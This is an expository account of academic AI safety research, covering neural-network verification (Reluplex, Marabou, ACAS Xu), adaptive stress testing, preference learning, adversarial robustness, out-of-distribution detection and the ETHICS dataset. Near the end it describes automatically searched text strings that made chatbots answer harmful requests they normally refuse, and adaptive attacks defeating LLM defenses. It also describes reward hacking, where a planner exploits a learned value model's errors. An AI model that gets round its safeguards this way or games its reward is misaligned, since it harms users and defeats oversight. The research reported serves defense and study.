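The Stanford Center for AI Safety divided its research into three themes. "Formal techniques" included writing precise requirements, proving that a system meets them, analyzing adversarial examples and generating test cases automatically. "Learning and control" covered safe exploration and safe planning. "Transparency" included fairness, explanations of a system's decisions, and the diagnosis and repair of faults. The center's faculty also took turns running a seminar, CS 521.

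### Why neural networks are hard to verify

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Engineers call it active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative.

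Once the active ReLUs are specified, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. A computer can then check whether any input breaks a requirement by using the simplex method, a standard and fast procedure for linear constraints. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one at a time.

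A tempting shortcut is to work out the range of each unit separately. Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. The first ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the second something between 0 and 0.5. These ranges only show that y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too weak to prove the requirement. But y cannot actually reach 1, because the first ReLU is 1 only when x is 1, while the second is 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

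Checking the cases gives the right answer:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Active | 0.5 to 1 | (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active | Inactive | Only 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | Only 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 0.5. Two of the four cases hardly exist, and a good solver should avoid spending time on cases like these.

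### How Reluplex delays the split

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and Kyle Julian with Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, presented a solver built on this idea, with a name that combines "ReLU" and "simplex". To prove a requirement, the solver searches for an input that violates it. Any such input gives the engineer a concrete counterexample, and the requirement holds if the solver exhausts the possibilities without finding one.

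The search works roughly as follows:

1. Represent each ReLU by two variables, *b* for the number going in and *f* for the number coming out. Write the network's arithmetic and the violation as linear constraints on all the variables.
2. Use simplex steps to find values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring for the moment whether *f* really equals max(0, *b*).
3. If some ReLU has the wrong output for its input, repair it by changing *b* or *f*. This may break another constraint, so return to step 2.
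4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem. Assume first that this ReLU is active and then that it is inactive.
5. Stop when all the values fit together, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues chose the number five by experiment. Their small example shows why repairs can be enough. They take a network whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be at least 0.5. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which leaves one ReLU with an output of 0.5 but an input of 0. To repair that ReLU, the solver raises its input, *b*, to 0.5, and then raises the network's input to match. After the solver adjusts the other ReLU, all the constraints hold, and it has found a solution without assuming which ReLUs are active.

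Reluplex also avoids splits by narrowing the range of each variable as it goes. This alone settles the earlier example. If y is greater than 0.5, the first ReLU must output more than 0.5, because the second never outputs less than 0. Then 2x − 1 is greater than 0.5, so x is greater than 0.75. The second ReLU must then be active too, so y = x − 0.5, and y can exceed 0.5 only if x is greater than 1. But x is at most 1, so there is no counterexample.

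Large networks still need some splits. In the main experiments, Katz and colleagues often had to split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs before the narrowed ranges settled all the others. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

### The test on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a table of more than 2 gigabytes to look up the right maneuver, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Researchers experimentally replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks also produce outputs for all the points between the table's entries, where nobody has checked them. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many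 cannot rule out a mistake between the tested points.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some on many of the networks and some on one. The times below are totals across networks and leave out runs that hit the time limit.

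| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
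| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each | Proved for all | 83 hours |

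The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. That is slow for 300 ReLUs, but other solvers did much worse. In a test on eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Two general-purpose solvers solved two each, and two others solved none.

When a solver finds a counterexample, people still have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong. The "weak left" counterexample was a real fault in the network, whose advice differed from the original table's. The researchers had already seen signs of the fault in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row led them to change their minds about the requirement instead. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and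 the researchers later decided that this was acceptable.

The team also used Reluplex to look for adversarial examples. For each of five arbitrary inputs, they checked whether any change up to a given size could alter one network's advice. For one input, ruling this out took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The researchers could prove robustness across all inputs at once only for small networks.

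Katz and colleagues acknowledged two further limits of the proofs. Reluplex used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. The researchers measured and corrected the rounding errors but could not guarantee that none had affected a result. The proofs also cover only a network's advice. Proving that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision would require combining them with a model of how the aircraft move.

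### Marabou

In 2019 the researchers introduced Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. It could divide a problem among several processors and load networks from standard file formats.

The current version of Marabou uses little of the original method. Its default search adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. When it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that this consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure. Marabou can also output a proof certificate for a separate program to check. This addresses part of the rounding problem, though not all of Marabou's features support certificates.

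Marabou came second overall in the 2023 verification competition and first among tools that run on ordinary processors. Researchers have used it to check whether users of computing clusters could gain an advantage by misstating their needs to a job-scheduling program. They could in some of the cases examined, but not in the vast majority. Others used Marabou to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test and were still used in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), which Barrett's team entered with Marabou.

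### Adaptive stress testing

An accident usually develops over many steps. A network's advice changes the aircraft's movement, which changes the sensor readings behind the next advice. Checking the network alone misses this feedback. To test whole systems, Kochenderfer's group had a different method, adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in "Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems" (2015).

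The method runs the system in a simulator and puts a second program in charge of its surroundings. At each step the second program picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or an unexpected turn by another aircraft. It learns by trial and error to cause an accident using disturbances that are as likely as possible. Its score is

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if there is no accident

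A near miss gets a smaller penalty, which guides the search towards an accident. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in an accident gets the highest score.

Suppose a sensor is right 90 percent of the time, slightly wrong 9 percent and badly wrong 1 percent. A drone crashes within three steps if the sensor is badly wrong twice, or if it is slightly wrong three times in a row. A particular sequence with two bad errors has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and the logarithms of the three factors add up to −9.3. Three slight errors have a probability of 0.09³ = 0.000729, and their logarithms add up to −7.2. The method would report the three slight errors, because they are about eight times as likely. An engineer imagining dramatic failures might well overlook them. Random testing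 would need around 1,400 runs, on average, to produce that sequence once, and real accidents are far rarer.

The group soon applied the method beyond collision avoidance. In 2018 Mark Koren, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. With deep reinforcement learning, they found more probable collisions than with tree search, and needed fewer simulations. In 2020 Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer combined the method with Marabou to test a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They found sequences of small image changes that made the aircraft leave the taxiway.

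The most likely accident isn't always informative, though. No driving software could prevent a collision in which a pedestrian walks into the side of a car, for example. In 2019, Anthony Corso, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore changed the score to favor collisions in which the car had behaved improperly, as well as accidents unlike those already found.

Adaptive stress testing can handle larger systems than Reluplex can, including a complete car or aircraft, because it doesn't require knowledge of how the system works inside. But it provides less certainty, since it can miss accidents that are possible. Its estimate of how likely an accident is also depends on the probabilities used in the simulator.

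### Learning preferences from comparisons

Sadigh's work was much closer to CHAI's. To drive as its passenger would like, a self-driving car needs information about the passenger's preferences, such as how they weigh speed against caution. The passenger's own driving is an unreliable guide to these preferences. In a 2017 experiment by Chandrayee Basu, Anca Dragan and colleagues, people tended to want a car that drove more defensively than they did.

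In "Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions" (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and two Berkeley colleagues proposed asking people to compare examples instead. Sadigh was finishing her doctorate at Berkeley. A person watches two short simulated drives and picks the better one. The program describes each drive by a few features, such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars, and uses the person's choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feature. This is reward learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants rather than relying on a goal written by hand.

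People answer inconsistently, so the program has to allow for mistakes. A standard model of the choice between drives A and B is

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is how good the drive is for that person. If the two drives are equally good, the person picks A half of the time. If A is better by 2, the person picks it 88 percent of the time.

Suppose the program considers two kinds of passenger equally likely. For a hurried passenger, the fast drive is better by 2, and for a cautious one, the slow drive is better by 2. If the passenger picks the slow drive, the probability that the passenger is cautious rises from 50 to 88 percent. Picking the slow drive a second time raises it to 98 percent.

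The choice of questions matters because people will answer only a limited number. The 2017 method constructs the pair of drives that should rule out the most remaining possibilities, whichever drive the person picks. Constructing each pair takes time, so Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh developed a version in 2018 that prepares several questions at once. The method could also choose two drives so similar that the person had to guess, so in "Asking Easy Questions" (2019), Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues changed the rule to take into account whether a person would be able to answer.

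The formula is also too simple because it treats human error as random noise, while people facing risk make mistakes that follow a pattern. Minae Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by using a model from behavioral economics to predict how people would act in risky situations. CHAI ran into a similar problem when it replaced the ideal player in an assistance game with real people.

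### No mention of advanced AI

Leech observed that the center did not mention AGI or alignment. This is good evidence of how the center presented its purpose, since the Stanford professors could have written about superhuman machines, as CHAI did. It is weaker evidence of what they privately thought, because the text comes mainly from material used to ask companies for $100,000 or $300,000 a year, and companies that make trucks or turbines have little reason to pay for research on extinction.

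At least one researcher at the center, Sadigh, worked on alignment. In the same year as her first paper on comparisons, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing and robot-control programs on human choices between video clips. OpenAI and other companies later used such comparisons to train chatbots. Stanford's work on AI safety also extended beyond the center. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was a doctoral student in Percy Liang's group, and Liang was not one of the center's four professors.

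The center's verification work is harder to connect to advanced AI. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network contains roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Faster solvers would narrow that gap, but verification also needs an exact statement of what the system should do. Engineers can specify exactly when an aircraft should turn right, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a general-purpose assistant to act in its user's interests. The collision-avoidance networks also don't make plans, so the question of whether they would resist being switched off didn't arise.

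The overlap between near-term and long-term safety therefore varied widely among the center's projects. It was large for preference learning and small for proofs about networks. Adaptive stress testing fell in between, because researchers can apply it to a system of any size as long as they can simulate the system's surroundings and recognize a failure.

### The center in 2026

Barrett and Kochenderfer still run the center, now with Grace Gao, who works on navigation and the safety of autonomous systems. Dill has retired from his professorship. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists him and Sadigh as affiliated faculty. In 2024, Reluplex won the CAV Award, a prize in computer-aided verification.

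Long-term risks entered the center's material gradually. A later edition of the company brochure, from around 2024, kept the three original themes but added Steve Luby, a professor of medicine whose entry reads "Epidemiology and existential risks". The website now lists five research areas, the original three plus governance and human-AI interaction. The center's *Executive Overview* (February 2026), written for companies, groups the work differently and includes an area called "Foundation Model Safety", which covers large language models and lists alignment as a topic. It also lists the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the center's sponsors, without dates or amounts.

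The center has also grown to more than 16 affiliated faculty and more than 30 graduate students. Most of the students still work on robots, aircraft, navigation, control or verification, and two list AI alignment as their subject.

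## Which groups studied why neural networks fail?

Several groups tried to explain why neural networks that classify images could still fail badly despite excellent test scores. Their leaders were Percy Liang at Stanford, Aleksander Madry at MIT, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, and Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song and David Wagner at UC Berkeley. These groups studied larger networks than the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which mostly verified small networks for aircraft and robots.

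Much of their work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier. Suppose a program multiplies each of an image's 1,000 pixels by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above 0. A photo of a cat scores 0.5. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. But an attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, to −0.5, and the program no longer answers "cat". Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

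### What the professors said about advanced AI

Liang made the most explicit connection to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In 2017 he proposed to study resistance to attacks, verification of machine learning software, systems that recognize the limits of their knowledge, and ways to specify a machine's goals in ordinary language. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, which describes a grant for this work, he thought the general principles were "reasonably likely to be relevant" to those risks, though their relevance would be much harder to check than progress on the topics themselves. He planned to spend about 20 percent of his research time on the agenda.

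By the end of 2019 Steinhardt, Liang's former student, was a professor at Berkeley with funding for students to work on robustness, learning people's values and combining different people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, which reproduces the funder's description.

Song and Wagner came from computer security. In 2017, Song and other researchers showed that a few stickers could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Open Philanthropy funded her work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", though her own reasons may have been different. Wagner and his student Nicholas Carlini became known for breaking other people's defenses, which they treated as a security problem.

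Madry's and Kolter's best-known papers on why neural networks fail do not discuss advanced AI. Madry's group wrote about self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection.

Researchers moved between the groups. Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, went to Berkeley as a postdoc with support from Open Philanthropy. Dimitris Tsipras, one of Madry's students, moved to Stanford, according to a grant record from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Both grants describe their work in the same words used for Song's.

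### Adversarial training

Early defenses against adversarial examples rarely lasted. Carlini and Wagner broke a prominent one, defensive distillation, in 2016, and a year later they got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Researchers had usually tested their defenses against known attacks, so a new attack could break them.

Madry's group started by defining the attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first specified which changes to an image an attacker may make, and then trained the network to do as well as possible against the worst of them. They wrote this as a min-max problem:

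min over θ of the average over all images of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the δ that makes L largest (the "max"), and the trainer chooses the θ that makes this largest L as small as possible (the "min").

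Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated both:

1. Start from a random point close to a training image.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. If a pixel has moved further than the rules allow, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
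4. Adjust the network to reduce its error on the altered image, and go on to the next one.

Steps 1 to 3 make up an attack called projected gradient descent. Training on the examples it produces is a form of adversarial training, an older method that had mostly used weaker, single-step attacks.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photos in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. A network that had trained normally classified 95.2 percent of unaltered test images correctly. The same kind of network gave these results after adversarial training:

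| Test images | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| Seven-step attack | 50.0% |
| Twenty-step attack | 45.8% |
| Seven-step attack prepared on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The defense worked much better on MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, where the strongest attack reduced accuracy only from 98.8 to 89.3 percent.

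When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attacker, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify normal images well. Larger networks did better, probably because resisting attacks requires a network to keep a whole region around each image on the correct side of a boundary, not just a single point.

The defense depends on how strong the attack in steps 1 to 3 is. To check whether that attack was missing worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It found many different harmful changes, but they did almost equal damage. The researchers concluded that other attacks using the same kind of information were unlikely to do much better. The search was good evidence for this, but it could not rule out a rare and much worse change. Mądry's team also published the networks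 and invited people to attack them.

### Certified defenses

Liang's group wanted a proof. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network together with a certificate, a calculation that limits the damage any allowed attack can do. If f is the score for a wrong answer minus the score for the right one, an attack succeeds when it pushes f above 0. And if no pixel can change by more than ε,

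worst possible f ≤ current f + ε × (largest total slope of f anywhere in the allowed range)

The slope measures how quickly f rises as the pixels change. Some earlier defenses had made it small only at the training images, and attackers exploited the steeper slope a short distance away. The certificate covers the whole allowed range. Calculating the largest slope exactly would take too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues used an optimization method called semidefinite programming to compute an upper bound on it, and trained the network to keep that bound low.

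They tested this on handwritten digits with a network that had a single hidden layer of 500 units. It misclassified 4.2 percent of normal digits. The certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the error above 35 percent. A strong attack raised it to about 15 percent, so the true worst case was between about 15 and 35 percent.

Kolter and Eric Wong had independently developed a certificate based on linear programming, which also worked on deeper networks. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two:

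| How the network was trained | Error under a real attack | Error limit, Stanford certificate | Error limit, Carnegie Mellon certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford method | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Carnegie Mellon method | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate was almost useless on the other group's network, even though both networks held up fairly well against the real attack. Proving that an arbitrary network was robust was very hard, but researchers could train a network to be easy to prove things about. Raghunathan and colleagues compared this to writing a computer program so that it can be verified. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), their follow-up, gave a tighter certificate that produced meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

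### Randomized smoothing

Neither these certificates nor solvers like Reluplex worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by using only the network's outputs. Their program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies each one with the network, and returns the most common answer. Other researchers had already proposed this method and used it on ImageNet, but they had proved weaker guarantees.

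Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The noise level is σ (sigma). The network gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

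Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the network gives the top answer for 90 percent of noisy copies, which leaves at most 10 percent for any other answer. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The distance between an original image and an attacker's altered version is calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 is enough to change one value by 0.64, or 1,000 values by about 0.02 each.

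The proof considers the worst network that would still give the top answer for 90 percent of an image's noisy copies. When an attacker changes the image, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. The top answer's share falls fastest if the boundary between the two answers is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, a shift of 0.32 only reduces the share from 90 to 74 percent. A shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50 percent, and beyond that the other answer could win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot justify a radius larger than 0.64.

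They certified 500 ImageNet test images. The certified accuracy in this table is the share of images for which the answer was correct and also provably stable:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Still, 49 percent was a strong result for a problem with 1,000 possible answers, where random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

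The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image. Classifying an image without certifying it needed only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program then gave no answer 12 percent of the time, and an attacker could make this happen more often. A certified answer can also be incorrect, because a network can make the same mistake consistently.

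### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks also fail when nobody is attacking them. A classifier trained only on handwritten digits will still label a photograph of a cat as a digit, often with high confidence. Dan Hendrycks, later a doctoral student at Berkeley with Song and Steinhardt, began working on detecting such cases at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) connected this work directly to AI safety and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One of their examples was a medical program that confidently diagnoses difficult cases when it should refer them to a doctor.

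A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which exaggerates differences. If there are only two categories and they score 5 and 2, softmax gives them 95 and 5 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91 percent.

The number is therefore a poor measure of how likely the classifier is to be right. But Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it was usually a little higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and they proposed using a low number as a simple warning that an input was unfamiliar. They measured how often a random familiar input got a higher number than a random unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 95 percent for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of scenes, but only 61 percent for a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text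 and then given text from blogs. The method worked worst when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones, which a person could easily overlook too.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as still hard to beat. At Berkeley he helped improve on that method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which trained detectors on a large, varied set of unusual examples. This helped the detectors recognize kinds of unusual input that were not in their training data. The paper also found that some programs trained to model CIFAR-10 photos rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the photos themselves.

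### From reliability to values: the ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks applied the methods of this research, large test sets and careful measurement of errors, to human values. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that test whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgments. Song, Steinhardt and CHAI's Andrew Critch were co-authors.

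The examples cover five areas:

- Justice: is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying that they deserve something?
- Duties: is this a reasonable excuse? If someone asks you to walk the dog, "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is, and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not.
- Virtues: does a character trait, such as honesty, fit what a person did?
- Well-being: which of two situations is more pleasant?
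- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

Paid workers wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabeled them so the researchers could discard any that people disagreed about. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement.

The best model averaged 71.0 percent on the normal test and 47.9 percent on a harder one, from which the researchers had removed many examples that a model could solve with superficial clues. Guessing would average 24.2 percent. GPT-3, given only a few examples instead of being trained on the dataset, averaged 39.3 percent on the normal test and 32.3 percent on the harder one.

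For the questions about well-being, a model learned to score each situation using the same comparison formula that Dorsa Sadigh's group used for simulated drives. The scores were often sensible but sometimes absurd. The model gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 but 11.5 to winning $101,101. It gave 0.2 to "My cup is half full" and −1.7 to "My cup is half empty". It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident.

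The models were also poor at detecting moral disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues used the measure from the 2016 paper to test whether a model's confidence could separate controversial stories from clear ones. The three models they tested scored between 56 and 69 percent, not far above chance.

ETHICS tests whether a model can predict moral judgments, but a model that predicts them well could still act against them. The judgments came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators agreed with 93.9 percent of the labels on commonsense morality, but the researchers had deliberately avoided divisive subjects. Researchers still use the dataset as a reference, for example in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

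### Does robustness research help with advanced AI?

Companies have their own reasons to want reliable systems, as Leech pointed out in 2020, so academic work on robustness might only speed up progress that would have happened anyway. Madry's finding that larger networks were more robust supports this view, because companies were going to build larger networks in any case.

His other results suggest the opposite. Adversarial training made the network less accurate on ordinary images, and so a worse product for most purposes. Few companies would accept that loss if nobody was attacking their customers, so it is not obvious that they would have paid for the research. Work on unfamiliar inputs fits Leech's argument better, because any company that sells a diagnostic program needs to know when a case is too different from the training data for the program to diagnose reliably.

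Others doubted that adversarial examples were the right kind of failure to study. People who worried about extinction were mainly concerned that a machine might pursue a harmful goal, which it could do even if it recognized every image correctly. Critch and Krueger's warning about false confidence also applies here, because a proof that no small change to the pixels will alter an answer could easily be mistaken for a proof that the system is safe.

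In reward learning, a machine can exploit a model's errors without any hostile intent. Suppose it learns a model of what people want and then searches for the plan that the model rates highest. Like the attacker's half of Madry's min-max problem, this search will tend to find the places where the model is wrong, in this case where its ratings are too high. If the machine relied on the well-being model above and had to choose between a car accident and the death of everyone on Earth, it would choose the deaths. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that a robust model of human values would eventually protect against reward hacking.

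This is a good argument for studying robustness, but it supports some of the research much more than the rest. A planning machine can consider situations completely unlike anything in its training data, so a guarantee about tiny changes to a photograph would not help it much. Mądry and colleagues had themselves called for better definitions of the changes an attacker might make. The certificates would be useful for advanced AI mainly if someone extended the underlying ideas to larger changes and to learned goals.

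In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues tried to identify the research that mattered most for safety. Robustness was one of their four main problems, along with monitoring, alignment and the safety of the setting in which people use a system. They emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks" and concentrated on problems likely to get worse as systems became more capable. This focus answers the objection that the topic is only about products, but someone still has to predict which problems will get worse.

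Open Philanthropy and Liang had also disagreed in 2017 about which problems were most promising, which the funder attributed largely to differing intuitions. Daniel Dewey, who handled the grant, had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was probably useful. Open Philanthropy left Liang's agenda fairly open and planned to continue the discussion as results came in.

### Robustness since 2020

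Robustness to small changes has improved slowly. In "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74 percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with Madry's 46 percent in 2017, with the same size of change and a stronger set of attacks. They predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90 percent however large the networks became. People would probably do no better, because some altered images no longer show what their labels say.

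Philanthropic funding for the topic continued until at least 2023, when a grant paid for two graduate students at UC Santa Cruz, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Several researchers in this section have also taken on other roles since 2020: Hendrycks co-founded the non-profit Center for AI Safety in 2022, Madry joined OpenAI in 2023, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

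Chatbots had the same weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou, Kolter and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of odd-looking text that made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They found the strings using openly available models, and many also worked on commercial ones. Defenders then repeated some of the mistakes of 2016 and 2017. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses for language models, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

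## Which other professors worked on AI safety, and on what?

Outside the larger groups, AI safety was usually a side interest for professors who already ran a lab in another subject. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 and 2018 grant rounds provide the nearest thing to a list of these professors. The 2018 round was narrower. The institute's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna said it focused on AGI safety and strategy (quoted in Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

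The grant lists leave out some professors who worked on AI safety. Scott Niekum, Joseph Halpern, Satinder Singh, Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy led no project in either round, though Tegmark was the institute's president. A grant also doesn't prove that a professor changed direction. Open Philanthropy, the first round's second funder, said in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The table is therefore based on what each professor published.

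| Professor | University and group around 2020 | Problem | Representative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Niekum | UT Austin, Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab | Trusting behavior learned from demonstrations | A practical limit on how badly such behavior could do (2018) |
| Satinder Singh | Michigan, reinforcement learning | Learning a person's wishes over many tasks | A limit on how often a machine surprises the person (2017) |
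| Stefano Ermon | Stanford, machine learning | Learning the goals of several interacting players | A method that recovers those goals in simulated games (2019) |
| Peter Stone | UT Austin, Learning Agents Research Group | Teamwork without prior agreement | A way to decide when to question a teammate (2020) |
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT, Computational Cognitive Science Group | How people coordinate | Simulated cooks that infer each other's intentions (2020) |
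| Michael Wellman | Michigan, Strategic Reasoning Group | Trading programs and market stability | A model of how fake orders mislead traders (2017) |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke, with philosophers and psychologists | Moral judgment | Kidney-exchange priorities learned from people's choices (2018) |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell, reasoning and causality | Blame and intention | A formula for degrees of blame (2018) |
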